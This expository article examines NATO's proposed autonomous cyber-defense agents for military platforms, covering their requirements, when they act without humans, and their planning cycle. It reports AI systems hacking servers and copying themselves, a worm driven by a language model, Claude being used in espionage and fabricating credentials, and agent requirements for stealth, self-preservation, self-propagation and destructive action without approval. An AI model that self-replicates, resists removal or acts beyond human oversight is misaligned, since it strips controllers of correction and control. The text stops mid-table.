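# Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agents for Military Networks

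## What these agents are and where the idea came from

An Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) is a proposed kind of military software. It would run on the computers of a vehicle, ship, aircraft or drone, search them for hostile software, and destroy or disable what it found, usually without asking a person first. A research group of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) designed it on paper between 2016 and 2019. The group's main product was a reference architecture, a shared template of the agent's functions and their connections that nations could use to build compatible versions.

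These agents are designed to fight malware, software that an attacker plants on a computer to spy on it, corrupt its data or take control of it. In *Initial Reference Architecture of an Intelligent Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, Kott, Mancini and colleagues (2018) define an agent as software that resides on one or more computing devices, perceives its surroundings, and acts on them and on itself to reach its goals. By that definition advanced malware is an agent too, and they pictured it fighting the defensive agent on the same machine.

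The agent is software that may run on a robot. CSIAC's *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, an article from a US defense information center, gives the example of a robotic vehicle that photographs roads and buildings for soldiers on foot. When a program on the vehicle tries to reach a website with a record of spreading malware, the agent detects the attempt and blocks the traffic.

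The vehicle in that example is a platform, the group's word for whatever carries the computers that the agent defends. A platform usually has several computers. One may steer, others may run the sensors or a weapon, and a battle management system receives tasks and reports the platform's status. These computers communicate with the rest of the force over a tactical network, the radio and data network that links units in the field. The units move, the network has little bandwidth, the enemy jams it, and commanders sometimes order radio silence so that the enemy cannot locate a transmitter. Command and control (C2) means the people, posts and systems through which commanders direct their forces. A C2 node, such as one in a tactical operations center, would supervise the agents whenever it had a link to them. The controller is the remote person or C2 node with the right to observe, direct and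 change an agent.

### Doers, not watchers

Military computers already have defenses. *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense of the Future Army* (Kott, 2018) listed firewalls, intrusion detection and alerting, and scripted removal of known malware. Antivirus software, the familiar form of scripted removal, compares files with a catalog of known malware and quarantines any matches. An intrusion detection system searches network traffic or event logs for attack patterns or odd behavior and raises an alert when it finds them. An analyst, who is usually somewhere else, must then decide how to respond.

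Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory, who chaired the NATO group, later summed up the distinction in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023), calling the agent "a doer, not merely a watcher". Kott grants that present tools take some action, such as stopping suspicious packets and quarantining files, but they do little planning. Against stealthy malware that keeps adapting, they do not compare several courses of action, carry one out over many steps, check whether it worked and change it if it did not. They also do little to restore a damaged system afterwards. People do this planning and repair today, and the agent would have to do it alone, sometimes within seconds. The distinction is not sharp, though, because Kott would have the agent fall back on simple "condition-action" rules when there is no time to deliberate, and it would then behave much like a good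 antivirus program.

Malware that gets deep enough into a device can also switch off the antivirus software or feed it false information, as CSIAC notes. Defensive software that runs on the same computer as malware therefore needs its own protection.

Systems closer to these agents came out of the *Cyber Grand Challenge*, a contest run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Teams were invited to build automatic systems that could reason about software flaws, write patches and install them on a network in real time. DARPA (2016) reported that in the August 2016 final, the machines competed for almost ten hours on software that nobody had analyzed before. They had to find and patch flaws within seconds and discover their opponents' weaknesses before the opponents did.

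In the second release of the architecture, Kott and colleagues distinguish the contest systems, which find and fix vulnerabilities in friendly software, from the agent, which finds and defeats the adversary's malware. Patching a vulnerability does not remove malware that has already exploited it, and removing the malware leaves the vulnerability open. The contest is good evidence that software can complete a defensive task at machine speed, but much weaker evidence that an agent can hunt malware that hides on the same computer and hunts the agent too.

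### The NATO group and its successors

NATO's Science and Technology Organization launched the group in September 2016 as research task group IST-152, "Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense and Resilience". Its scientists came from 11 countries, according to *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (Théron and Kott, 2019). The first release was written by people at the US Army Research Laboratory, the French company Thales, the Fraunhofer research organization in Germany, NATO's cyber defense center in Tallinn, and universities and schools in Rome, Brno, Bordeaux and Warsaw. The group's task was to write the architecture and a technical roadmap, which NATO members could use as a starting point when buying such software.

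In October 2017 the group held a three-day workshop at the Czech Technical University in Prague. It was unclassified and open to NATO's partner countries, and Kott and Michal Pechoucek of the university chaired it. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) presents the workshop's findings under eight questions. Most concerned engineering, including where the agent would operate, what data it could read, what actions it could take, and how it would plan and learn. Another was how to ensure that it took no undesirable destructive actions.

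Two participants, Ryan Thomas of the US Air Force and Martin Drašar of Masaryk University, were less optimistic than others. They wrote that agents on systems able to kill would need either much tighter scrutiny or narrower powers, and suggested keeping the weapons physically out of an agent's reach. They also expected agents to introduce new classes of error. They left open whether an agent would be worth the extra training and certification on systems that need stable communications to decide quickly or accurately.

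The first release of the architecture appeared in March 2018 and Release 2.0 in September 2019. The first release covers a single military vehicle, while Release 2.0 covers platforms in general, uses a drone as its example, and adds an explicit list of requirements. Théron and Kott, writing as the group finished its work, still described the architecture as very preliminary. They expected everyday military use to be at least 10 to 15 years away, or 2029 to 2034 at the earliest, and wanted an industry working group to continue the research.

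An international working group followed. Paul Théron of Thales was its chairman by December 2020, when *La cyber défense autonome* (Theron, 2020) presented the idea to a French audience. The first international conference on such agents, AICA2021, was held online in March 2021, although its official venue was the École Militaire in Paris. By late 2022 the working group's lead was Nate Evans of Argonne National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory that has built a prototype. Kott edited a book on the subject, published in 2023. Its opening chapter extends the idea beyond the armed forces to self-driving cars and industrial robots, which also have no security specialist on board.

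AI has advanced considerably since 2018, when Kott wrote that it could not operate intelligently on a real battlefield. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), a research agenda, describes AI agents that now plan and execute complex tasks in cyber attack and defense outside the laboratory. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports that the White House's March 2026 cyber strategy pledged to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defense and disruption. Neither development establishes whether a capable agent can run inside a vehicle on a small processor with no link to a data center, a limit Kott treated as a separate obstacle.

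### What the group assumed

The group narrowed its problem with four assumptions. It considered one platform at a time. At least one computer on that platform is already infected with malware, or is suspected to be. Communications with the rest of the force are intermittent at best and may fail altogether. The platform may have no crew, and any crew it does have has neither the skill nor the time to fight malware.

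Under these conditions, the usual centralized defense fails because sensors cannot send their data to a distant center and analysts there cannot remotely remove the threats they find. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) proposes keeping such centers for office systems, and for command and control (C2) systems in peacetime. Agents would defend C2 systems in combat, communication systems, weapons, and the automation that runs equipment such as a ship's air conditioning and lifts.

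The group assumed that malware is already inside, so the agent's job is to fight it there, and prevention is left to others. To support this assumption, Kott and colleagues cite the US Government Accountability Office, which found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the major weapon programs that underwent operational testing between 2012 and 2017. The finding makes entry plausible but doesn't measure how often enemies get in.

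Release 2.0 illustrates one route, in which technicians connect infected maintenance equipment to a parked vehicle. The malware crosses to the vehicle's management system and starts scanning for the battle management system. Agents on the vehicle's computers detect the scanning, alert one another, and have diagnostic warnings sent to headquarters. They then isolate their systems until the maintenance team finds the malware. This example is rather easy and barely covers the conditions that are supposed to make the agent necessary, since the vehicle never leaves its encampment, the messages get through, and skilled people are on hand for the recovery.

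The agent's responsibility is also limited to software. It protects the availability and integrity of the platform's computerized functions against malicious code. If a drone starts to fly strangely, another monitoring system or a person has to notice.

### What the agent has to do

Release 2.0 lists 17 key requirements, which the architecture meets through five functions, from sensing to learning. The table restates the requirements in plain words and combines related ones. Most use "shall", which normally marks an obligation in engineering specifications, while three use the softer "should". An asterisk marks the requirements that have caused the most dispute.

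| Subject | What the agent must be able to do | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth and self-preservation* | Stay on the platform permanently with the least chance that malware will notice it; work on compromised computers; resist compromise itself | shall |
| Autonomy* | Decide and act in real time without outside support when necessary, including when communications fail | shall |
| Destructive action* | Delete or quarantine software and data without asking, within its rules of engagement and after weighing risk against benefit | shall |
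| Detection and response | Observe everything in its area of responsibility, find malware, and destroy or degrade it | shall |
| Understanding | Hold its own model of the environment and make sense of what it observes | shall |
| Access | See all relevant communications traffic; observe and influence every computing element under its protection, including those in sensors and actuators | shall |
| Planning | Make plans that the adversary will not find obvious, and carry them out | shall |
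| Harsh conditions | Run with little memory and processing power, and under unusual temperature, pressure or acceleration | shall |
| Human control | Let a remote or local controller observe, direct and modify its actions when the need arises and circumstances permit | shall |
| Reporting | Supply data on request that help the controller judge whether the agent is trustworthy | shall |
| Collaboration | Work with other friendly agents when conditions permit | should |
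| Learning | Learn the enemy malware's techniques, both in operation and offline | should |
| Self-propagation | Copy itself to another friendly device, only in exceptional and well-specified cases of military necessity | should |

The group defines stealth as the agent's ability to keep malware from detecting its presence and activity. Self-preservation covers the measures it takes to survive an attack and recover. The group wants both because it expects malware that knows about the agent to try to destroy it. But several other requirements make these goals harder to meet. An agent that reports to its controller or asks another agent for help has to send messages, and the malware may see them. Broad access makes the agent a valuable target, because an attacker who captured it would gain its access to the whole platform. Software that hides well and resists removal is also harder for its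 owners to inspect. The provision for self-propagation revives an old dispute about "good viruses".

Kott and colleagues write that when an agent takes destructive action, nobody can guarantee the safety of friendly functions and data, and the agent may break the computer it is defending. Rules of engagement, which are limits set in advance on what the agent may do, where and under what conditions, reduce this danger but don't remove it. The group argues for accepting the remaining risk in war because the damage must be weighed against the death or destruction that the enemy will cause if the agent does nothing. That argument holds when there is a real attack, but damage done after a false alarm prevents no harm, so much depends on how well the agent can tell real attacks from false alarms.

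Theron and colleagues add that, as a last resort, a safe agent might call a human supervisor, enter a fail-safe mode (a restricted state for when it can no longer act safely) or, if no other option remains, destroy itself. Self-destruction is hard to reconcile with the demand for self-preservation.

The group meant to keep people involved, and it listed the controller's right to intervene as a requirement. That right applies only when "circumstances permit", however, and under the group's own assumptions they often will not. In 2023, Kott went further, arguing that even a supervisor with a working link should stay out of a fight in progress, because events move too fast for human judgment, and should adjust the agent's goals and constraints instead. These two reasons for autonomy, broken links and slow human judgment, call for different designs. An agent that acts alone only because the link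 is down can hand control back when the radio returns, but restoring the link does very little to help a human who is too slow to intervene.

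## Deciding when the agent must act without a human

The designers gave four reasons for letting the agent act alone. It may have no trustworthy link to anyone, attacks may outpace people, cyber experts are scarce, and a crew in combat is busy with other tasks. These reasons don't apply equally to every system. They justify far more autonomy for a drone flying under jamming than for a headquarters network with good links and analysts on duty.

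### Lost and spoofed communications

If nobody can reach the jammed drone, the agent must either act alone or do nothing, and doing nothing also has consequences. When radio silence is normal for a mission, as Théron and Kott expect for autonomous weapons, commanders can prepare by setting the agent's limits before takeoff.

Spoofing, in which an attacker forges messages, is a harder problem. Kott points out that one of the first things sophisticated malware may do is degrade or spoof the communications of a system that depends on a remote monitoring center. The platform could then look healthy to the center while the agent received orders from the attacker. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) therefore has the agent follow a reply from its C2 node only if it can authenticate the reply. An agent that rejects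 a forged message still has no genuine orders, so it is on its own again, much as if the link had failed.

The argument for letting an agent act without a human is weak at headquarters, where the network has several routes to the outside and an analyst can telephone someone or walk to the affected machine. Malware may still cut off a single computer, which is a reason to have a local agent that can defend the machine for a few minutes until help arrives. That agent needs much less authority than a drone's agent needs for a whole flight.

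The agents that most need autonomy will also tend to be the least capable. In an appendix to the architecture by Kott and colleagues, Thomas and Drašar expected agents at fixed sites to have enough power, processing capacity and connectivity for the most complicated tasks. They expected agents on vehicles, soldiers or missiles to have only intermittent links and small processors.

### Scarce experts and busy crews

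Experts are in short supply partly because there are so many threats to handle. Ko (2020) reports in *Cyber Autonomy* that the AV-TEST Institute was registering over 350,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day, about four every second, and that organizations took an average of 39 days to patch a vulnerable system in 2018. Ko concludes that training more people can't close the gap, because people learn far more slowly than the threats multiply. Kott adds that the number of systems needing a defender keeps growing.

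These figures show that people can't inspect every malicious file by hand, but the figures are little help in deciding whether an agent on a particular platform must act unsupervised. One expert can look after many platforms if most of them rarely need attention. If 200 vehicles each send one question a day and an analyst needs five minutes for each, answering them all takes less than 17 hours, so a single desk staffed around the clock could keep up. But if an attack triggers all 200 questions at once, the last answer comes almost 17 hours later.

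The shortage of analysts is a good reason to automate routine work and save people for the hard cases, especially at headquarters, where they are within reach. This is close to Ko's view of autonomy as a partnership, distinct from full automation, in which people supply the strategy and software supplies the speed and scale. The shortage hardly matters for the jammed drone, because analysts couldn't reach it however many there were.

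The argument about crews is also weaker than it first appears. Théron and Kott expect the complexity, speed and scale of events to overwhelm even the operators who monitor security. A vehicle's crew is even less able to keep up, but its members know things the agent does not, such as whether they will need the radio in the next minute. An agent could ask the vehicle's commander one yes-or-no question before it restarts the radio. Answering would be a burden in a firefight, but probably a smaller one than losing the radio without warning. Overload is a reason to keep questions few and simple, but it justifies never asking only if even those questions would distract the crew dangerously.

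### How fast attacks move

Kott and colleagues wrote that the group's 2017 workshop called for agents that react "far faster than human reaction time". Kott later gave the example of an attacker who takes control of a fast-moving car or a plane in flight.

Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second group, which then steals data or locks up files for ransom. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarizes the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident response business, reports that the median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This drop is weaker support for the demand for speed than it seems, because the hand-off comes before the damage. It has become so quick because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, but the second group still has to use them.

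The same investigations found that intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. An agent that responds within a second of detecting a spy saves very little time, because nearly all of the delay comes before detection, so better detection helps much more against espionage than a faster response does.

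Some attackers were already using AI heavily in 2025, although Kutscher did not consider it the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation, detected that September, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude model against roughly 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at times performing several operations a second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Claude also made up some results, including login credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check everything, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

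The method spread anyway, and by September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported it in every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One intruder used a single stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that orchestration now separated high-risk attackers from the rest, as technical skill once had.

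Government tests also show AI carrying out long attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute built a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The institute estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

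The AI-run intrusions that Anthropic timed took hours, which is long enough for human judgment. The attackers themselves paused for a few minutes to approve the next stage. A headquarters with an analyst on duty can often do the same before responding, although it has to notice the attack first and the attacker chooses when to strike. The analyst also can't follow several operations a second, so any approval has to cover a stage of the response rather than each step.

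The last step of an attack can be much faster. Malware already in place may need only one command to erase a disk or shut down an engine, and only software can block that command in time. The speed argument is strongest here, and it applies to headquarters as well as to the drone. But it supports only narrow authority to stop certain acts at once, not general authority to hunt for and delete malware. None of these incidents and tests involved the control computers of a vehicle or weapon, so they can't show how often such a strike comes without hours of detectable preparation.

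### The 2019 forecast of autonomous malware

Théron and Kott based part of their case on a forecast that enemies would plant "autonomous intelligent malware" able to find its own paths through a system, identify its own targets, and plan and carry out attacks on them. Seven years later, much of this exists in the laboratory.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that used a language model to work out a new attack for each machine. Ordinary worms also copy themselves from machine to machine, but they carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploit stops them. Anyone can download the model, which ran on a single graphics processor. The worm ran for seven days without an operator in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. Over 15 runs, it took control of 23 machines on average and copied itself to about 20. It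 succeeded in 44 percent of its attempts to exploit a weakness, but when one copy failed, others tried again. It also succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts against flaws that became public only after the model's training, because it could read the published advisories during the attack.

The worm took days, but Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) recorded a faster chain in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They gave a model one prompt on a server in Canada and did not intervene again. The model broke into a server in the United States, copied itself there and started the copy. That copy spread to a server in Finland, and the next copy reached one in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

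Both experiments favored the attacker. Every target had a planted weakness and no defensive software. Guan and colleagues also deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide. Neither experiment tested whether malware could hide from a defender and fight it, as the malware in the 2019 forecast would. In one of the real operations that Anthropic disrupted in 2026, a Russian espionage group came closer by having AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware and rebuild the malware until they no longer did. But the AI was a cloud model that the group directed from outside, so the malware itself did none of this reasoning.

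Jamming would hamper this kind of malware too. Copies of the worm on small devices have no model of their own, so they send queries to an infected machine with a large graphics processor. The model in the experiment needed a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which a small drone is unlikely to carry. Jamming the drone's link would therefore cut the worm off from its model as well as the agent from its controller. Malware on a jammed drone would have to follow a script or run a much smaller model on board. So far, the forecast has come closer to being true for well-connected networks than for the isolated platforms that prompted it.

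### Twenty-eight seconds in the life of an agent

The designers' best-known illustration of the agent acting alone is the short scenario "Twenty-Eight Seconds in the Life of an AICA". It first appeared in the CSIAC article, and Release 2.0 reprints it. The agent Blue-17 defends one device, which could be an Android phone. A C2 node, Blue-C2, controls it, and its peers Blue-19 and Blue-23 defend other devices. Red-35 is the enemy's malware.

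| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Blue-17 begins to monitor network traffic and scan logs |
| 0.1 s | Red-35 gets onto the device, and Blue-17 does not notice |
| 0.2 s | Red-35 starts its work; Blue-17 detects suspicious activity and infers a probable compromise |
| 0.22 s | Blue-17 asks its controller for instructions |
| 3 s | With no answer from the controller, Blue-17 asks Blue-19 and Blue-23 |
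| 5 s | Both peers receive the request |
| 10 s | The wait for the peers times out, and Blue-17 chooses another course |
| 12 s | Blue-17 blocks or redirects Red-35's communications |
| 23 s | A reply arrives from Blue-23, but its signature is invalid |
| 28 s | Blue-17 concludes that the enemy controls Blue-23 and quarantines or destroys its software |
| 28.3 s | Blue-17 overwrites Blue-23 with a fresh copy of itself |

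The scenario's durations are explicitly illustrative and do not represent the speed of any real hardware or software. The scenario is therefore not evidence that an agent can work this quickly, or that malware will force it to. The least realistic duration may be the tenth of a second between infiltration and detection, given that Mandiant's median for that interval was 14 days.

Blue-17 spends most of the first 12 seconds waiting for replies, first from its controller and then from its peers. If it had asked all of them at 0.22 seconds and given the peers the same seven seconds to answer, it would have timed out at about 7 seconds instead of 10. But it would have sent more messages while the controller might still have answered, giving Red-35 more traffic to notice. A longer wait would not have helped, since the only reply came from a peer that Blue-17 judged to be under enemy control. Whether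 the bad signature justified destroying that peer is a separate question about trust between agents.

### Autonomy by degree

Blue-17 is fully autonomous, in that no person intervenes at any point. According to the scenario, such an agent must be highly confident in both its detection and its response. The scenario also describes a semiautonomous version, which would contact the C2 node and wait for a human analyst's instructions when its confidence in a detection was low or moderate.

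An agent that defers to people when its confidence is low also needs a rule for what to do when they don't answer. In the scenario, Blue-17 was unsure and asked for confirmation. When it got none, it acted anyway, though it began by isolating Red-35 in a honeypot, a decoy system where it could watch what the malware did.

Release 2.0 has only part of a rule for when the agent must act without a human. In one of its examples, the agent asks the C2 node whether to delete a suspicious program. If an authenticated order comes back, the agent checks whether it can carry it out, answers "will do" or "cannot do" with an explanation, acts, and reports the result. If no order comes, the agent makes a local decision. The example doesn't specify how long the agent should wait, or whether the lack of a reply should widen or narrow what it may do. One cautious arrangement would let the agent act on confident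 detections with or without a link. In doubtful cases, it would ask the C2 node when it had a link. Without one, it would contain the suspect program and keep trying to reach the node.

Replies can also arrive late, when the agent is halfway through its own plan. Kott calls for a clear protocol to hand responsibility from the agent to a remote center and back, with coordination to keep the two from interfering with each other.

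### How long to wait for a reply

A worked example shows what the right time-out depends on. Suppose that malware needs 40 seconds on average to do irreversible harm. The figure is invented, and real malware could be much faster or slower. Suppose also that the time follows an exponential distribution, so that the risk of harm in the next second stays the same for as long as the harm has not happened. The chance that the malware finishes within *t* seconds is then

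1 − e^(−*t*/40)

The risk is about 7% after 3 seconds, 22% after 10 seconds and 78% after 60 seconds. For Blue-17's 12 seconds, it would be about 26%.

The agent should run that risk only if a reply may come and would lead to a better action. Let *p* be the chance that the link works, and let reply times over a working link again be exponentially distributed, with a mean of 5 seconds. Assume that the malware is real and that a reply always leads to the right action, which does no harm. If the agent acts without a reply, it stops the malware but sometimes breaks something the mission needs. Count the malware's harm as 1 and the average harm from acting without a reply as 0.2.

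The agent can now compare acting at once with waiting one more second. If the malware finishes during that second, the loss rises by 0.8, from 0.2 to 1. The chance of this is about 1 in 40, so waiting adds 0.8/40, or 0.02, to the average loss. If a reply arrives during that second, the agent avoids the loss of 0.2. Waiting is better only if the chance of a reply in the next second is above 0.02/0.2, or 10%. A working link delivers a reply at a rate of 20% per second, so the agent should keep waiting only while the link is more than 50% likely to be working.

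Every second of silence makes that less likely. The odds that the link works start at *p*/(1 − *p*) and shrink by a factor of e^(−*t*/5) after *t* seconds without a reply. They reach even odds, and the agent should stop waiting, at

*t* = 5 × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) seconds

If *p* is 50% or less, the agent should act at once. The table gives the time-outs for this malware and for malware that needs an hour on average.

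| Chance that the link works | Time-out, 40-second malware | Time-out, one-hour malware |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | act at once | 15 s |
| 50% | act at once | 26 s |
| 60% | 2 s | 28 s |
| 80% | 7 s | 33 s |
| 90% | 11 s | 37 s |
| 99% | 23 s | 49 s |

An agent on a jammed drone, with a 10% chance of a working link, should act immediately if the malware is fast. If the malware is slow, even this agent loses little by waiting 15 seconds for its controller to respond.

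These replies take 5 seconds, which fits an automated C2 node better than a person. If a human analyst takes ten minutes on average to reply, an agent facing the 40-second malware should never wait, however good its link. Against the one-hour malware, with a link that is 90% likely to work, it should wait about 15 minutes. A headquarters network facing the AI-run intrusions of 2025 and 2026 is in roughly this second situation, so a person can usually make the decision.

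The results are sensitive to the assumptions. If acting without advice does half as much harm as the malware, rather than a fifth, the time-out for the 40-second malware and a 90% link rises from 11 seconds to about 21. The chance of a false alarm also favors waiting, which is the reason for deferring to a human when confidence is low. Real attacks go through stages, so assuming a constant risk probably overstates the danger at first and understates it later.

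The agent can also give a human more time to respond by containing the suspect program before asking for help. Blue-17 did not block Red-35's communications until 12 seconds had passed. If blocking them at once had slowed the malware from 40 seconds to an hour, Blue-17 could have used the longer time-outs in the right-hand column. However, containment after a false alarm may block a message that the mission needs.

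An agent that estimates the chance of a reply from experience can get it wrong. After enough unanswered calls, it would put the chance below 50% and stop waiting for a reply when it faced fast malware. The Blue-17 scenario includes a very similar warning, that the agent should not learn that requests to its controller are generally fruitless. An enemy could teach the agent this lesson by jamming the link for a few days, then attack once the link was working again. A minimum wait, written into the rules of engagement, would guard against this, but it would delay the agent by a few seconds whenever the link really was dead.

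## Building the agent's decision cycle

If no reply comes before the time-out, the agent has to work out a response alone. Kott and colleagues divide this work into steps they adapted from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The agent senses its surroundings, identifies the world state (its estimate of the condition of the platform, the threat and itself), plans, selects a plan, executes it and learns from the result.

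The steps share four data stores. The world model describes what belongs on the platform, in healthy and degraded condition, along with known threats. The state history records how far the platform is, and has been, from its intended state. The world dynamics store holds patterns of change, such as which state tends to follow a given action, with a confidence estimate for each. The goals store holds what the agent is meant to achieve. A temporary working memory carries data from one step to the next.

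| Step | What starts it | What it reads | What it writes | When it goes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A need for data, or a plan that needs watching | Logs, files, network traffic, the agent's own condition | Cleaned data | – |
| World state identification | New data | World model, state history, world dynamics | Updates to the same three stores | Asks sensing for more data if the state is unclear |
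| Planning | A state that looks wrong, or a plan that is working badly | Current state, list of possible actions, world model, world dynamics | Candidate plans | Asks for a more precise state |
| Action selection | A candidate plan | Plans, goals, technical constraints | The chosen plan, stored in world dynamics with the state that led to it | Asks planning for a better plan |
| Action execution | A chosen plan | The plan, the platform's configuration | A list of effects to watch; updates to world dynamics | Adjusts or revises the plan if an action fails or does harm |
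| Learning | Feedback from actions and surroundings | Recent experience, existing knowledge | Updates to the stores | – |

The agent needs the return paths because it will rarely identify what is wrong on its first look at a problem. Kott and colleagues write that the exchange between selection and planning won't become an infinite loop, but they set no limit on the number of rounds. A builder would have to add a limit, probably on time.

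In an appendix, Théron goes further and argues that the order of the steps should change with circumstances. He bases this on his study of a firefighter, "Lieutenant A", who was caught in gunfire as three police officers shot at two attacking Rottweilers. Lieutenant A went through two rounds of decision-making in about five seconds, and drew on more mental resources in the second as the danger grew. Théron wants agents to be just as flexible, with a stock of "reflex" responses for moments of extreme stress. One man's experience is weak evidence for a software design, and an agent that reorders its own steps would be harder to test. Théron also leaves open when and why each component should call another.

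### Sensing and identifying the world state

The agent collects data about itself, the host computer and the network. It converts the data to a common format, combines related items and removes duplicates. It cleans messages from friendly agents and the C2 node the same way, because the enemy may try to feed it bad data.

Even reading a file can reveal the agent, because malware may intercept the request to the operating system. Kott and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent that needs to stay hidden should sense only on demand. They warn that this policy could keep the agent from receiving outside orders, because it wouldn't be listening for them.

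During world state identification, the agent then looks for signs that it is running inside a virtual machine or a debugger, where an enemy might be analyzing it. It also classifies processes and files as friendly or hostile and compares current activity with a baseline of normal behavior. The designers think such a baseline is attainable because most army systems have precisely defined operating parameters. This is plausible for a vehicle whose software seldom changes, but less so after an emergency repair or a change of payload.

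In the paper's example, the vehicle again picks up malware during maintenance, but this time the malware becomes active on the battlefield. The agent does not detect the infection entering the vehicle management system. When the malware tries to connect to the battle management system, the agent notices an odd connection and flags both systems. After a failed integrity check, it becomes more confident that the battle management system is compromised. The malware next tries to infect the communication system. The agent notices another odd connection but does not detect that the attempt succeeds, so it still lists that system as only possibly compromised. If it now called for help by radio, its message would pass through a system that the enemy controls.

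In the example, the agent grows more confident with each clue, but there is no formula for how much; Bayes' rule is one option. Suppose that one battle management system in a hundred is compromised, and that an odd connection is 50 times more likely on a compromised system than on a healthy one. The connection raises the odds of compromise from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about 34%. If a failed integrity check is 20 times more likely on a compromised system, it raises the probability to 91%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the clues are independent. If a single botched software update could cause both, the second clue should count for less.

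### Growing a tree of plans

A world state that looks wrong triggers planning, which relies on two functions:

*fa*(state) → the set of feasible actions

*fw*(state, action) → the set of possible next states, perhaps with probabilities

In the designers' example, a vehicle is in combat when the agent finds that a system file has changed and detects an unfamiliar radio transmission. *fa* returns three options: do nothing, shut down radio Y, or shut down the entire computer system. *fw* then predicts the state each option would lead to. For example, shutting down radio Y may cause weapon system Z to malfunction. The agent applies *fa* to each predicted state and *fw* to each new action, then repeats the process. Each path through the resulting tree is a candidate plan, consisting of a sequence of actions and the states they should produce.

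The tree grows fast. If *fa* returns 20 actions in every state and *fw* predicts three outcomes for each, every state has 60 branches. There are 3,600 paths after two steps and 60⁵, or about 778 million, after five. A processor that could check 10,000 paths a second would need more than 21 hours to check them all.

Kott and colleagues acknowledge that the agent will probably have to prune the tree, but they don't say how. It could look only three steps ahead, which leaves 216,000 paths and takes about 22 seconds, but it would miss an enemy countermove at the fourth step. It could instead keep the four most promising actions and the two most likely outcomes of each. That leaves 8⁵, or 32,768, five-step paths, which take about three seconds.

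Dropping unlikely outcomes is risky, however. If shutting down radio Y has a 5% chance of disabling the weapon, an agent that ignores outcomes less than 10% likely will treat the action as harmless. It is safer to prune actions than outcomes, and to keep every severe outcome.

Rules about the order of steps could also shrink the tree. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that existing AICA designs don't formally restrict how an investigation may proceed, so an ambiguous attack could lead an agent to shut down its own side's services. It proposes a learned model of cause and effect that confines the agent to valid sequences of investigative steps. It also objects that AICA designs decide mostly by correlation. This objection applies more to some of the proposed learning methods than to *fw*, which is supposed to predict an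 action's effects.

An enemy also makes prediction harder. A tree that weights outcomes by probability treats the malware's response as random, but capable malware will choose the most damaging one. Game theory models this kind of opponent. In the game FlipIt, which Martin Drašar discusses in an appendix to the architecture, an attacker and a defender compete for control of one computer, and neither can see who holds it without making a move. The defender has to decide how often a clean restart is worthwhile. This resembles the agent's situation, but Drašar cautions that nobody knows how to model an adversary's aims realistically.

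*fw* is probably the hardest part to build. The architecture's planning chapter proposes rules or trained neural networks that engineers prepare before the mission and update when the vehicle is overhauled. Theron and colleagues suggest that the agent could learn both functions from experience. Yet the learning chapter calls it "extremely unlikely" that anyone can build a complete enough model of how a computer or network will respond to actions. If so, the planner must work with a flawed *fw*, and its errors accumulate. A function that is right 90% of the time at each step gets an entire five-step path right only 59% of the time. This favors short plans and frequent checks against the actual state of the system.

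### Choosing a plan

Planning sends its proposals to action selection one at a time and keeps looking for more. Action selection compares the predicted states with the agent's goals. Kott and colleagues give three examples of goals: keep the vehicle's information intact, keep the crew safe and achieve the mission's tactical objective. The goals' relative importance may change during the mission. Action selection also considers how effective, fast and risky each plan is. It removes parts that don't fit the situation and adds precautions.

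The designers give no formula for combining goals. A simple one multiplies how well each goal would be met by the goal's weight, adds up the results, and averages over the possible outcomes:

score = Σ (probability of outcome) × Σ (weight of goal) × (degree to which the outcome meets it)

Suppose the agent has found an altered file and has three plans. The table shows how well each plan is expected to meet three goals, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the vehicle is parked, the goals are weighted 0.6 for identifying the attacker, 0.3 for integrity and 0.1 for the mission. In combat, the weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. All the numbers are invented.

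| Plan | Identify attacker | Integrity | Mission | Score when parked | Score in combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant decoys and watch | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | **0.63** | 0.53 |
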